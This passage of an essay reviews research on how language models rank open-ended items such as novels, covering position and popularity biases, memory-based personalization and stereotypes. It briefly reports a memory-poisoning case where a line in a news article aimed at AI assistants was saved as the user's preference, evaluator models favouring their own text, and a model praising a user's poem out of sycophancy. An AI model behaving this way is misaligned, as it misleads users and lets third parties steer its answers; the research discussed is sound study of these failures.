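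Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. Part of the improvement since GPT-4o reflects changes in the rules, which the older models weren't trained on. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 prompts. All the figures date from March 2026, so they don't cover the October rules on memory and agency.

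The tests reveal very little about rankings. They have fewer than three prompts for each clause on average, and a grader can only fail a reply that breaks a clause. A model might get a perfect score whether it always answered the novels question with the same ten English and American books or gave a different list every time.

### What the public preferred

OpenAI has also asked the public about its defaults. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. The prompts were ones for which the ideal answer may be subjective. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. GPT-4o wrote one of the four replies, and the other three were meant to cover different realistic opinions on how best to answer.

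The researchers then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average, and agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some changes as a result, which appeared in the September 2025 Spec.

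An average of 80% still allows for sharp disagreement on particular questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone on some of them. Each participant also judged individual replies, one prompt at a time, without necessarily considering wider social effects. This limitation matters a great deal for rankings, because someone comparing four lists of novels can decide which one they would like to receive but can't see the effect of millions of people receiving the same list.

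### Preferences that nobody chose

When the rules don't determine an order, a model still has to put something first. Blumer and colleagues studied what determines a model's pick by giving models choices in which neither option is better. They used three sets of items: 200 numbers below 1,000, the 100 most common female and 100 most common male names in the 2020 US census, and 199 fictional city names invented by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

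The items in each set were arranged in a random circle, and each item was paired with its two neighbours. A model paraphrased the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until there were 50 versions. Each model tested then compared 200 pairs per set, in both orders and with all 50 wordings, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per set.

The researchers then tested 29 features to see which ones winning items had in common. For comparison, they simulated three models that followed an arbitrary order of preference. For each feature, the table gives the share of comparisons in which the item with more of it won.

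| Feature | Five real models | Three arbitrary orders |
|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 0.70–0.79 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Name begins with a vowel | 0.60–0.76 | 0.40–0.48 |
| Name more popular for babies in 2020 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Name more popular for babies in 1960 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Name more common in the census | 0.45–0.52 | 0.47–0.59 |
| Name has more soft, "bouba" sounds | 0.53–0.62 | 0.48–0.58 |

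All five models strongly preferred larger numbers, although 700 is not a better number than 300. They also favoured primes, at rates from 0.60 to 0.73. The effect in the paper's title was much weaker. People tend to match the invented word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones, and the models slightly preferred rounder-sounding names. But one of the arbitrary orders scored 0.58 on that feature by luck, which is within the models' range.

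The popularity results are the most suggestive for rankings. Models preferred names that were fashionable in 2020 to those that were fashionable in 1960, but how common a name was in the whole population made almost no difference, perhaps partly because every name in the test was already very common. Still, what a model treats as popular may reflect a particular period.

Wording also affected the results. For each important feature, the researchers compared results across the 50 versions of the question and found larger differences than chance would explain. One cause was asking which name the model "would put first", to which it nearly always answered with the name that came first in the alphabet, as if the task were sorting. Commands made the model more likely to choose whichever option it read first. Words that suggest decisiveness or judgment also had this effect, more than aesthetic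 or psychological words did. "Rank the greatest novels" and "Which novels do you love most?" may therefore produce different lists for reasons that have little to do with what the two questions mean.

In the experiment with cities, Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced names in themed runs, such as Springdale, Summerwind, Autumnwood and Winterfell, and 18 names in a row came from the game The Sims 4. When the model later compared the cities, it consistently favoured some themes, including mythology and The Sims, over others, including medieval trades and chess. Blumer and colleagues add that newer models sometimes divide a list of 50 into five themed groups of ten without being asked to. If a model lists novels in the same way, one Russian novel could lead to two more, and the list's variety would depend on which themes the model happened to start.

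This evidence applies only indirectly to novels. The researchers used mostly smaller and cheaper models, and a model has no relevant basis for choosing between 412 and 87. Novels have reputations, so a model trained on thousands of essays about *Don Quixote* has good reason to prefer it to a forgotten thriller. Arbitrary preferences are most likely to matter when there is no good reason to choose one novel over another, as may be the case with *Middlemarch* and *Moby-Dick*.

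### The same question asked twice

Some of these preferences can be turned into a measure of instability. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name it read 82% of the time. A model with a settled preference would choose the same name in both orders, so the name it read first would win exactly half the time. A little arithmetic shows how far Haiku was from this. Take one pair of names and one wording, and let p₂ be the share of cases in which the first-presented name wins in both orders, p₁ the share in which it wins in one order, and p₀ the share in which it wins in neither. Then:

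(2p₂ + p₁) / 2 = 0.82, and p₂ + p₁ + p₀ = 1, so p₂ − p₀ = 0.64.

Haiku therefore changed its choice in at least 64% of cases when the names swapped places. By the same calculation, the minimum was 26% for Haiku's choices between numbers and only 2% for GPT-5 Mini's choices between names. With cities, however, GPT-5 Mini chose the first option just 39% of the time, so it changed its choice in at least 22% of cases, favouring the option it read last. A model that is consistent on one kind of item may not be on another, so nobody can assume that it will be consistent on novels.

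Answers also vary when the request is identical, because each reply is a random draw. Even the small model that kept returning to about 18 shades of blue could easily have given two different answers to a user who asked twice. In a list of ten, small uncertainties multiply. Suppose a model always gives the same nine novels and fills the tenth place with any of five others, each equally likely, and that the first eight places consist of four pairs of neighbours, each equally likely to appear in either order. Two lists then have the same tenth novel one time in five and the same order in all four pairs one time in sixteen, so they match completely only one time in 80, even though they always share at least nine titles.

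Counting identical lists therefore overstates how much the answers differ. Someone who wants ten good books loses little if fourth and fifth place swap. If the novels are on a par, a changing order may be more accurate than a fixed one. But a user who sees a single numbered list cannot tell that the order would have been different a minute later. A change in the titles is more serious, because an author who appears on half the lists reaches half as many readers as one who appears on all of them.

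### Rankings that include the model's maker

The question "What are the best AI assistants?" is as open-ended as whether *Middlemarch* is better than *Moby-Dick*, but a model's developer has a stake only in the answer about assistants. Price, accuracy, privacy and writing style all matter, and a small change in how much each one counts could put almost any leading product first.

OpenAI prohibits its models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI or other language model providers as a goal, and users and developers cannot override this rule. In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan who is short of money wonders whether to upgrade. The model should compare the plans and point out that the free one may be enough. Replying "You should definitely upgrade!" would violate the rule. A model may, however, recommend a paid plan when that clearly fits the user's aims. OpenAI has also promised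 never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

These rules deal with deliberate promotion, but a model could favour its maker without any such goal. Its training data may include a lot of text about the maker's products, and raters who work for the company may like answers that praise those products. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found good evidence of a related bias in models that grade text. These models tend to score their own writing above other writing that people consider equally good, and the bias was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own work.

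That finding concerns a model's prose, so it doesn't establish that models rank their makers' products too highly. It could still affect OpenAI's compliance figures, because GPT-5 Thinking is both the grader and the top scorer. Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against replies that people had labelled, which makes a large error less likely but might not remove a small preference for the grader's own style.

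If ChatGPT ranks ChatGPT first, that doesn't by itself prove bias, because ChatGPT might deserve first place by a reasonable standard. A better test is to compare where a model ranks its maker's product with where other companies' models rank it when asked the same question. If every model put its own maker first, at most one could be right by any single standard, and each user would see only one of the lists.

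## Popularity as the default

A model that names the novels most people would name is reporting other people's taste and doesn't need any of its own. This takes more than counting, because popularity can mean several things, and the text a model mainly learns from is a poor guide to some of them.

### Four things called popularity

A novel may be popular because people often mention it, many readers like it, or experts rate it highly. For a language model, the amount of training text that discusses the novel also matters.

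On Goodreads, where readers give books one to five stars, a widely discussed book can have a lower average score than a less discussed one. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) lists *The Girl on the Train* with 78,438 reviews and an average of 3.56, and *The Hate U Give* with 10,729 reviews and an average of 4.66. More people must still have liked *The Girl on the Train*, because an average of 3.56 requires at least 28% of its reviewers to have given it four or five stars. That is about 22,000 people, twice the number who reviewed *The Hate U Give*.

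Experts often disagree with ordinary readers. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 measures of quality for more than 9,000 novels published in the United States. Novels favoured by experts, such as those on college syllabuses, tended to score lower on Goodreads, although novels longlisted for awards tended to score higher. *Ulysses* had about 125,000 ratings, averaging 3.75, while the first Harry Potter book had more than 8 million, averaging above 4.3. *Popularity/Prestige* (Porter, 2018) plotted 1,406 authors by their number of Goodreads ratings and the number of scholarly articles about them. Stephen King had far more ratings than Herman Melville but far fewer articles.

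The New York Times asked 503 writers, critics and other book lovers to name ten books each from the 21st century, Kreizman recalls in *On the Making of That New York Times Best Books*. It then let its readers vote. The two lists of 100 had 39 books in common, according to the newspaper's note, which is reproduced in The Greatest Books' *Readers Pick Their 100 Best Books of the 21st Century*.

To measure how much training text mentions an item, researchers need a model whose training data is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, used OLMo, an open model trained on 7.4 trillion tokens. They counted how often each of 2,000 people, places, organisations, works of art and products appeared in the text. They then asked the model which item was more popular in every pair within a category, and turned its choices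 into a ranking.

The ranking from the larger of two OLMo models had an average correlation of 0.80 with the number of mentions, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Wikipedia page views had a correlation of 0.76 with mentions. Among the 200 most-mentioned works of art, the correlations with mentions were only 0.39 for the model and 0.16 for page views, so the number of mentions poorly predicted how often people looked up these works. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models follow their training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia. The reported correlations don't quite establish this, because none directly compares the model's ranking with Wikipedia.

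### How text can reverse a majority

Suppose readers fall into two groups. Group 1 contains 20% of readers but writes 80% of the text about novels. In group 1, 70% of people prefer novel P to novel Q, and in group 2 only 30% do. If the people who write have the same tastes as the rest of their group, support for P is:

- **Weighted by text:** 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- **Weighted by readers:** 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

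A model that learned only from the text would report that most people prefer P, even though most prefer Q. If it always named the leading novel, P's share would rise from 62% of the text to 100% of the answers, and the 62% of readers who prefer Q would get the novel they like less.

In this example, an average member of group 1 writes 16 times as much as an average member of group 2, but a smaller imbalance would also reverse the result. If group 1 writes a share t of the text, support for P in the text is 0.3 + 0.4t, so P leads when t is above one half. That happens when an average member of group 1 writes more than four times as much as an average member of group 2. Differences of this size are easy to imagine, since most readers never publish anything about a novel and a few critics write for a living.

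The text-weighted answer isn't always worse. If group 1 consisted of Hume's good judges, P might deserve its lead. But people also write a lot because they are paid to, have a thesis to finish or are fans, and none of these reasons makes them better judges.

### Reasons to answer with favourites

Popular novels give people something in common. A person who has read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* can follow a newspaper column that mentions Big Brother and can discuss the book with a colleague, while an equally good but obscure novel offers neither benefit. Someone who asks for the ten best novels may want novels that offer these benefits. Readers seem to agree fairly well on which novels these are. Feldkamp and colleagues cite a study that found a large overlap between the books Goodreads users label classics and those on college syllabuses. They also cite a survey in which Dutch readers agreed more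 about how literary a novel was than about how enjoyable it was.

Ranking by popularity also makes a model's answers more predictable. Anyone can check a list of the most-rated or most-taught novels against published figures, which leaves less room for the arbitrary preferences that Blumer and colleagues found. The check works only if the model states what it is counting. Open Syllabus, an organisation that collects university reading lists, does this in *The OS Analytics Top 100 Books of the 21st Century* (2024), which warns that "most frequently taught" does not mean "best".

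A more ambitious argument is that a crowd judges better than an individual. Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, gives conditions under which this is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group voting between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

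The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may not have one. If they don't, a million votes for *Middlemarch* show that many people like it, but not that it is better than *Moby-Dick*.

The independence condition causes trouble even if there is a correct answer. Readers who have never met may have studied the same novels at school or seen the same film adaptations, so they tend to make the same mistakes. They also copy each other. In one model of copying, each voter follows an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose that 100 people each copy a well-known critic half the time and otherwise judge for themselves, and that everyone's own judgment, including the critic's, is right 60% of the time:

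- When the critic is right, each of the others is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the majority is almost certainly right.
- When the critic is wrong, each of the others is right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the majority is almost certainly wrong.

The majority of these 101 people is therefore right about 60% of the time, no more often than the critic. With these numbers, a very large crowd is no more accurate than the critic if people copy the critic more than one time in six.

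Even when people rate books independently, their ratings might reveal little about what one reader will enjoy. *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings from 67,012 users. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences between readers for 30%. The 30% mostly reflects how generous readers are with stars, which doesn't affect how they would rank books. The 3.5% matters more, because it implies that even a perfect measure of a book's average appeal would have a correlation of only about 0.19 with one reader's rating.

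Rosenbusch and Korthals go too far in advising people looking for an enjoyable book to place no value at all on a stranger's opinion. People mostly choose books they expect to like, so ratings hide some of the differences between books. Differences between books also accounted for more of the variation among experienced reviewers, at 7.7%. Still, their result is a good reason not to present a crowd's favourite as a prediction of what a user will enjoy.

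### The Music Lab experiment

Copying can also determine what becomes popular in the first place. This is hard to study in real markets because history happens only once, so nobody can see which other books might have become classics. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) avoided this problem in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several histories side by side.

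They built a website with 48 songs by bands that almost nobody had heard of. Across two experiments, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited from a site for American teenagers and young adults. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and download it free. Each experiment ran as follows:

1. The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants, about 1,400 people, to an independent group. They saw only the names of the bands and songs.
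2. It assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each. They also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.
3. Every song began with no downloads in every world, so any differences between worlds had to develop along the way.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, which is much closer to a numbered top ten.

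In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, with bigger hits and worse failures. The hits also varied from world to world. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its success in the independent group. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

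Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. This comparison calls for some caution because the two experiments had different participants, 36% of whom were female in the first and 74% in the second. The researchers doubt that this mattered much. Comparisons within each experiment don't have this problem because participants were randomly assigned to groups.

*Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which researchers reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed the false ranking to new arrivals. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the whole market.

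A model's lists of novels could have a similar effect. If a model keeps naming *The Great Gatsby*, some users will read it and write about it. That writing can enter the training text of later models, which then become more likely to name the book. In the example of novels P and Q, this would increase P's lead in the text even though most readers at first preferred Q. A widely used model would also influence readers as the critic does in the copying example, but with a far larger audience.

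The Music Lab results can't show how strong this feedback would be. People may follow a list of novels less readily than a list of songs, since reading *Ulysses* takes weeks and downloading a free song takes seconds. But they may also give a model's list more weight than a download count, because it looks like a considered verdict. The researchers could also see that success was partly luck by comparing eight worlds, and people who all use the same model have no other worlds to compare.

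### Twenty million forced choices

Some evidence about whose favourites a model reports comes from questions about places. For *The silicon gaze*, published in January 2026, Kerche, Zook and Graham put 20.3 million queries to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini between March and May 2025. The title adapts the "male gaze", a term from feminist film theory, to describe how a model presents the world from the viewpoint of the people who built it and wrote its training text.

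The audit covered 197 countries, American and Brazilian states, American and British cities, and neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. The researchers wrote 311 comparisons, from fairly measurable ones such as which country has the fastest-growing tech sector to wholly subjective ones such as which has better "vibes". They produced each ranking in four steps:

1. They asked about two places at a time, for example "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?"
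2. An instruction told the model to reply with just one name and said that it had to pick one.
3. They asked about every pair in both orders, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries for each comparison of countries.
4. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model rejected it both times. If the two answers conflicted, neither place scored.

A country could therefore score anywhere from −196 to 196. About 16% of comparisons ended in ties or refusals. These were most common for insulting questions, such as those about stupidity or ugliness, and least common for questions about topics such as safety and political stability.

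The model gave the same answer to a repeated query 97% of the time, but its choices could still form a cycle, such as choosing novel A over B, B over C, and C over A. Adding up points produces a ranking even then, so the exact positions are less reliable than the broad pattern.

That pattern mostly favoured rich and Western places. France ranked first for bread and for "artsy" people, while much of Africa and the Arabian Peninsula ranked near the bottom for both. On "Where is smarter?", every high-income country was in the top group and most African countries were in the lowest, though it is doubtful that a model should rank peoples this way at all. In the three cities, the model tended to rate people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents.

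There were exceptions. ChatGPT ranked Iran first for its poetry traditions and Costa Rica first for its vibes, and it scored Nigeria and Brazil highly for music. The university's summary, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026), leaves out these results when it says that the model "systematically favours wealthier, Western regions".

Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings by five overlapping kinds of bias:

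| Bias | How it works | Example from the audit | Possible effect on a list of novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Places with plenty of accessible text, mostly in English, do better | French bread beats breads from sub-Saharan Africa | Novels with little English commentary are missing |
| Pattern | Words that often appear together shape the answer | Phrases such as "smart Finns" raise a country's rank | *Ulysses* rises because it often appears near "greatest novel" |
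| Averaging | Many different sources merge into one broad impression | Iran's rank for poetry probably rests on Rumi and Hafez | One author stands for a whole country |
| Trope | Familiar stereotypes fill gaps in knowledge | Costa Rica's vibes echo its slogan "pura vida" | Russian novels seem profound and French ones romantic |
| Proxy | Things that are easy to count replace things that are not | Venture capital stands for entrepreneurial spirit | Prizes stand for merit |

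The last column is an extrapolation, since the audit did not include novels. The five explanations are also less certain than the rankings. The researchers could not inspect the training text, and they say that their discussion is interpretive and that they did not test the rankings against other data. Some of the explanations can fit opposite results. For example, a shortage of text is supposed to have pushed Western Sahara down for musicians but Iran up for poetry. Mozafari and colleagues, who could count the mentions, provide firmer evidence that the amount of text matters.

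All the queries were in English, so the audit can't show whether the model would give the same rankings in Arabic or Portuguese. This matters because the researchers attribute much of the pattern to English-language sources. They cite previous work that put English at 93% of the training data for earlier GPT models.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026) that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default" and avoids endorsing stereotypes. The company also objected that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave.

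The point about older models is fair, and the researchers warn that rankings may shift as models change. The point about forced choices is only partly convincing, because a request for the ten best novels also forces a choice. And when the researchers asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world without forcing a choice, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it named were all high-income and mostly Western.

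### Famous wrong answers

Questions with a known answer are a cleaner test of whether models favor famous names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark called PopMCQ. It takes factual questions with four possible answers and changes only the wrong options, using Wikipedia page views to measure how famous each one is. In one case, a model chose Marguerite of Valois when the right answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici.

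The researchers tested 22 open models and a few commercial ones. In one version of the test, every wrong option was more famous than the right one, so any mistake counted as a popular one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most famous options 66% of the time in this version, and the researchers report this one model's figure as the rate at which models chose popular but wrong answers. Llama-3-8B did so 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

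It is more informative to ask whether a model makes more mistakes when the wrong options become famous. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 874 questions that each take several steps of reasoning:

| Model | Random wrong options | Famous wrong options | Obscure wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
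| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |

Famous wrong options did not hurt the four small models, and Gemma did better with them. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a famous name unrelated to the question can be easy to rule out. But the two commercial models lost 6 or 7 points, and OpenAI's o1-mini lost nearly 6. This is some evidence that fame misleads the stronger models, but the effect is much smaller than you would expect from the 66% figure.

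The researchers also devised a correction that makes a model less likely to choose famous options. When the right answer was the least famous option, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 28 points across eight models. Those questions aren't a hard test, because a program that always chose the least famous option would get them all right. When the right answer was the most famous option, the correction still raised accuracy by about 2 points, so it does more than penalise fame.

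PopMCQ tests factual questions in English, where choosing a famous name over the right one is a mistake. Choosing *Don Quixote* for a list of the ten best novels is not the same kind of mistake, because its fame may be part of what the user wants. Favoring famous works is riskier when the request is narrower. For example, a model asked for the best novels about lighthouse keepers could suggest *To the Lighthouse*, which is very famous but has very little to do with lighthouse keeping.

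## The user's context as the default

Rosenbusch and Korthals found that a book's average rating is a poor predictor of how much a particular reader will enjoy it. A model that follows the context default instead uses what it knows or guesses about the person asking, from a taste mentioned in the question to an inference from a first name. Some of these clues are much better reasons than others to change a list of novels.

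### "Best for you" and "best"

A recommendation is meant for a particular person. When someone asks a librarian "What should I read next?", the librarian will usually ask which book they last enjoyed, because a list of masterpieces doesn't help a reader who wouldn't finish any of them.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, tried to measure what this kind of knowledge is worth. They used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies to their own prompt, to estimate what users value and how much their tastes differ. They then simulated a service that picks one of ten models' replies, and predicted how often users would prefer its choice to the reply of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample:

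- **Knowing only the prompt:** 54%
- **Knowing only the user:** 55%
- **Knowing both:** 65%

Giving Gemini an instruction that described the user's tastes worked about as well as switching models. However, the simulation assumed that the service already knew each user's tastes, and those tastes concerned accuracy, length, tables and links. Knowing that a reader likes short answers may not help a model choose which novel to recommend.

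Research that asked people to judge replies has found less benefit. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of people's preferences about how a model uses its memories of them, concludes that adding relevant personal information doesn't necessarily improve the user's experience. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* reports that people found personalized replies no better than generic ones, although language models acting as judges widely rated them as better. A company relying on such judges could conclude that its personalization was working when its users saw no improvement.

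Even a well-chosen personal list ranks books by how well they fit a particular reader, so it can become wrong if that reader's taste changes. That is a different question from which books experienced critics judge best, which doesn't depend on who is asking.

Many people who ask for the best novels also want something to read, so a model can give a general list and add that someone who loved *Wolf Hall* might start with *War and Peace*. The user's taste then affects where they start but not which books are on the list.

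### Five sources of context

The table orders context from the most to the least directly supplied.

| Source | Example | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "The ten best novels for a nervous flyer" | Choosing every title to fit |
| Earlier in the conversation | The user has been planning a seminar on empire | Fitting the list to the seminar, if the question seems to be part of the plan |
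| Memory | The user praised two thrillers last spring | Suggesting a thriller, if the user wants something to read for pleasure |
| Language or location | The question is in Hindi | Replying in Hindi and preferring editions the user can read |
| Name or writing style | The user is called Mei, or makes spelling mistakes | Nothing about taste |

If a user's question mentions a nervous flyer, that detail changes what is being asked, and a model that ignores it gives a wrong answer. A detail from ten minutes earlier is nearly as good a basis for the answer, because the user probably remembers giving it and can object if the model misapplies it. But people change the subject without saying so. Someone who has spent an hour choosing a gift for a teenage nephew may then ask for the best novels out of curiosity, and a list of young adult fiction would puzzle them.

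### A thriller fan writes a syllabus

Memory is riskier because the user may have forgotten what it contains. Suppose a lecturer once told a model that they love thrillers, and now asks for ten novels for a first-year literature syllabus. The lecturer still loves thrillers, but the books are for the students.

*PairPref* (2026) tests cases like this one. It pairs each stored preference with two situations, one in which the preference should shape the answer and one in which the model should set it aside. When writing answers, eight models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 4% to 18%. In one case, the stored preference was for single-origin coffee poured by hand, and the user wanted help choosing a drink at a market stall that didn't sell any. The model rejected everything on offer and advised going to another shop. A similar model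 might well put John le Carré on the syllabus, which a lecturer could defend, but then add six more spy novels.

Making models follow stored preferences more closely could lead them to misapply those preferences more often. *BenchPreS*, which tests whether models leave preferences out of messages to other people when appropriate, found that the models that followed preferences most closely also misapplied them most.

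Models also judge facts about a user to be relevant more often than people do. The Language Interaction Lab (2026) paired facts about real users with new questions and asked three people and five models whether each fact should change the answer in any way. The people said yes for about 20% of the facts, and the models said yes for 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, so checking with a second model would not have corrected the difference.

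The memory itself may be wrong. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what memory systems store after a user accepts a single proposed arrangement, and found that three quarters of the memories they kept described the arrangement as a general preference. The proportion was 35% when the user carried on with the activity without explicitly agreeing. In the same way, a system could store "Yes, a thriller would be good for the train" as "likes thrillers".

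Some stored preferences did not come from the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), models summarised a news article that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved that line as the user's preference every time. A publisher could use the same method to promote its novels.

*HabitusMem* (2026) proposes recording each preference with the evidence for it, where it applies and whether it still holds. A note such as "enjoyed two thrillers on holiday, leisure reading only" would then not affect which books an assistant recommends for a syllabus. Tracking where a preference applies seems harder than tracking whether it still holds. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that giving an assistant a file of notes helped it keep up when a preference changed, but did not help it tell apart the contexts in which different preferences applied.

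Tastes that users never state are even harder for models to account for. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested how well 54 models could infer them from records of people's daily lives. Even with the fullest memory, accuracy levelled off at about 73%.

### The best novels, asked in Hindi

A question in Hindi is good evidence that the person reads Hindi. It justifies replying in Hindi and noting which of the novels have been translated into Hindi. It is much weaker evidence of the person's taste, since a student in Lucknow may be asking because they want to read novels from outside India.

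A model can go wrong here by translating the list it would give in English, which has a heavy share of English and American books, or by assuming that a Hindi speaker wants Indian novels. Either list might leave out something the user would have valued. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of research on variety in model outputs, notes that models give culturally different answers to the same question in different languages.

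Premchand's *Godan* is one of the most admired novels in Hindi. If it belongs among the ten best novels when the question is in Hindi, there seems to be little reason to leave it out when the question is in English, since English translations exist and the language of the question doesn't change the book's merit. A model that includes *Godan* in its Hindi list but never in its English list is either flattering Hindi readers or overlooking the novel when it answers English readers.

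Language also differs from nationality. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), a study of advice about personal relationships, found that asking in a language and describing a person from that culture affect a model's replies differently. A developer therefore can't learn how a model treats Hindi speakers by writing "I am from India" in English. Location doesn't establish nationality either. A request from Delhi may justify recommending editions sold there, but the user may be a tourist.

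### Guesses from names

People's names and ways of writing carry some information about them, and a model could in principle use it to make better guesses. A small example shows how strong a clue would have to be. Suppose lovers of historical fiction would rate novel H at 9 out of 10 and everyone else would rate it at 4, while all readers would rate novel G at 6. If p is the probability that this user loves historical fiction, H has the higher expected rating when:

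9p + 4(1 − p) > 6, so p > 0.4.

If 30% of all readers love historical fiction and a user's first name raises the probability that they do to 35%, the name should not change the ranking. If the user says they love it, and the probability rises to 90%, the historical novel H ranks well ahead, with an expected rating of 8.5.

The awkward cases are just above the threshold. If a name raised p to 0.45, recommending H would increase the average rating from 6 to 6.25, but 55% of the people with that name would get a novel they rate at 4 instead of one they rate at 6. Those readers would not know that their name was the reason.

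In practice, demographic clues seem weak. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three Llama models predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. The test used only difficult pairs, on which several AI judges disagreed, and guessing would have been right half the time.

| Information about the user | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
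|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | 55.0% | 54.1% | 53.9% |
| Examples of the user's own past choices | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |

Demographic details helped the smallest model by about three points and did not help the largest. The largest model gained most from seeing what the person had chosen before. These are older models, and the choices were between chatbot replies, not books, but the result is a reason to prefer evidence of a user's taste to demographic details.

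OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether users' names led to harmful stereotypes in replies from the company's products. The researchers took real first messages from users and generated replies as if the users had different names. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies for harmful stereotypes. The study covered six models, two genders and four racial groups.

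On random English chats, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, and the quality of replies did not differ significantly. The rate was higher for story-writing, at over 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates were generally lower for race than for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The low average is only slightly reassuring for lists of novels, because a random sample of chats includes many questions about grammar or arithmetic, where a name is unlikely to affect the answer, and a request for novels is much more like a request for restaurants.

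Across tasks, harmful stereotypes were also about twice as common when GPT-4o mini got the user's name from its memory feature as when the user had written it in custom instructions. The wording of a request could matter even more. When one person's request was for "5" projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, how often ChatGPT chose each meaning varied with the name. Changing "5" to "some" removed the difference.

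Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found in *Stereotype or Personalization?* that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations for four American groups, whether users stated their identity or only hinted at it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) cites work showing that models also associate names with particular cultures, with pronounced biases for Korea, India and Russia. A model could therefore recommend Dostoevsky to a user called Dmitri because of the user's name rather than the quality of the novels.

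The size of such effects is uncertain. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) warns that a study may reach different conclusions depending on whether it signals an identity through names or through another cue. A model that shows no bias when names change may still show bias when dialect changes.

### Agreement that grows with familiarity

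A model with a lot of context about a user may also be more likely to agree with them. Excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is hard to measure for matters of taste because evaluators must distinguish ordinary politeness, such as accepting that a user loves *Atlas Shrugged*, from declaring it the best novel ever written because the user loves it.

One experiment in *The Memory Trap* (2026) closely resembles a ranking question. Claude Opus 4.8 read two poems, learned that the user had written one of them, and had to say which was better. Without any memory, it chose the other poem in all 40 replies. With a note about the user in memory, it chose the user's poem in 26 of 40, including all four replies in which the note said that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart. The poems were the same, and the note wasn't about poetry.

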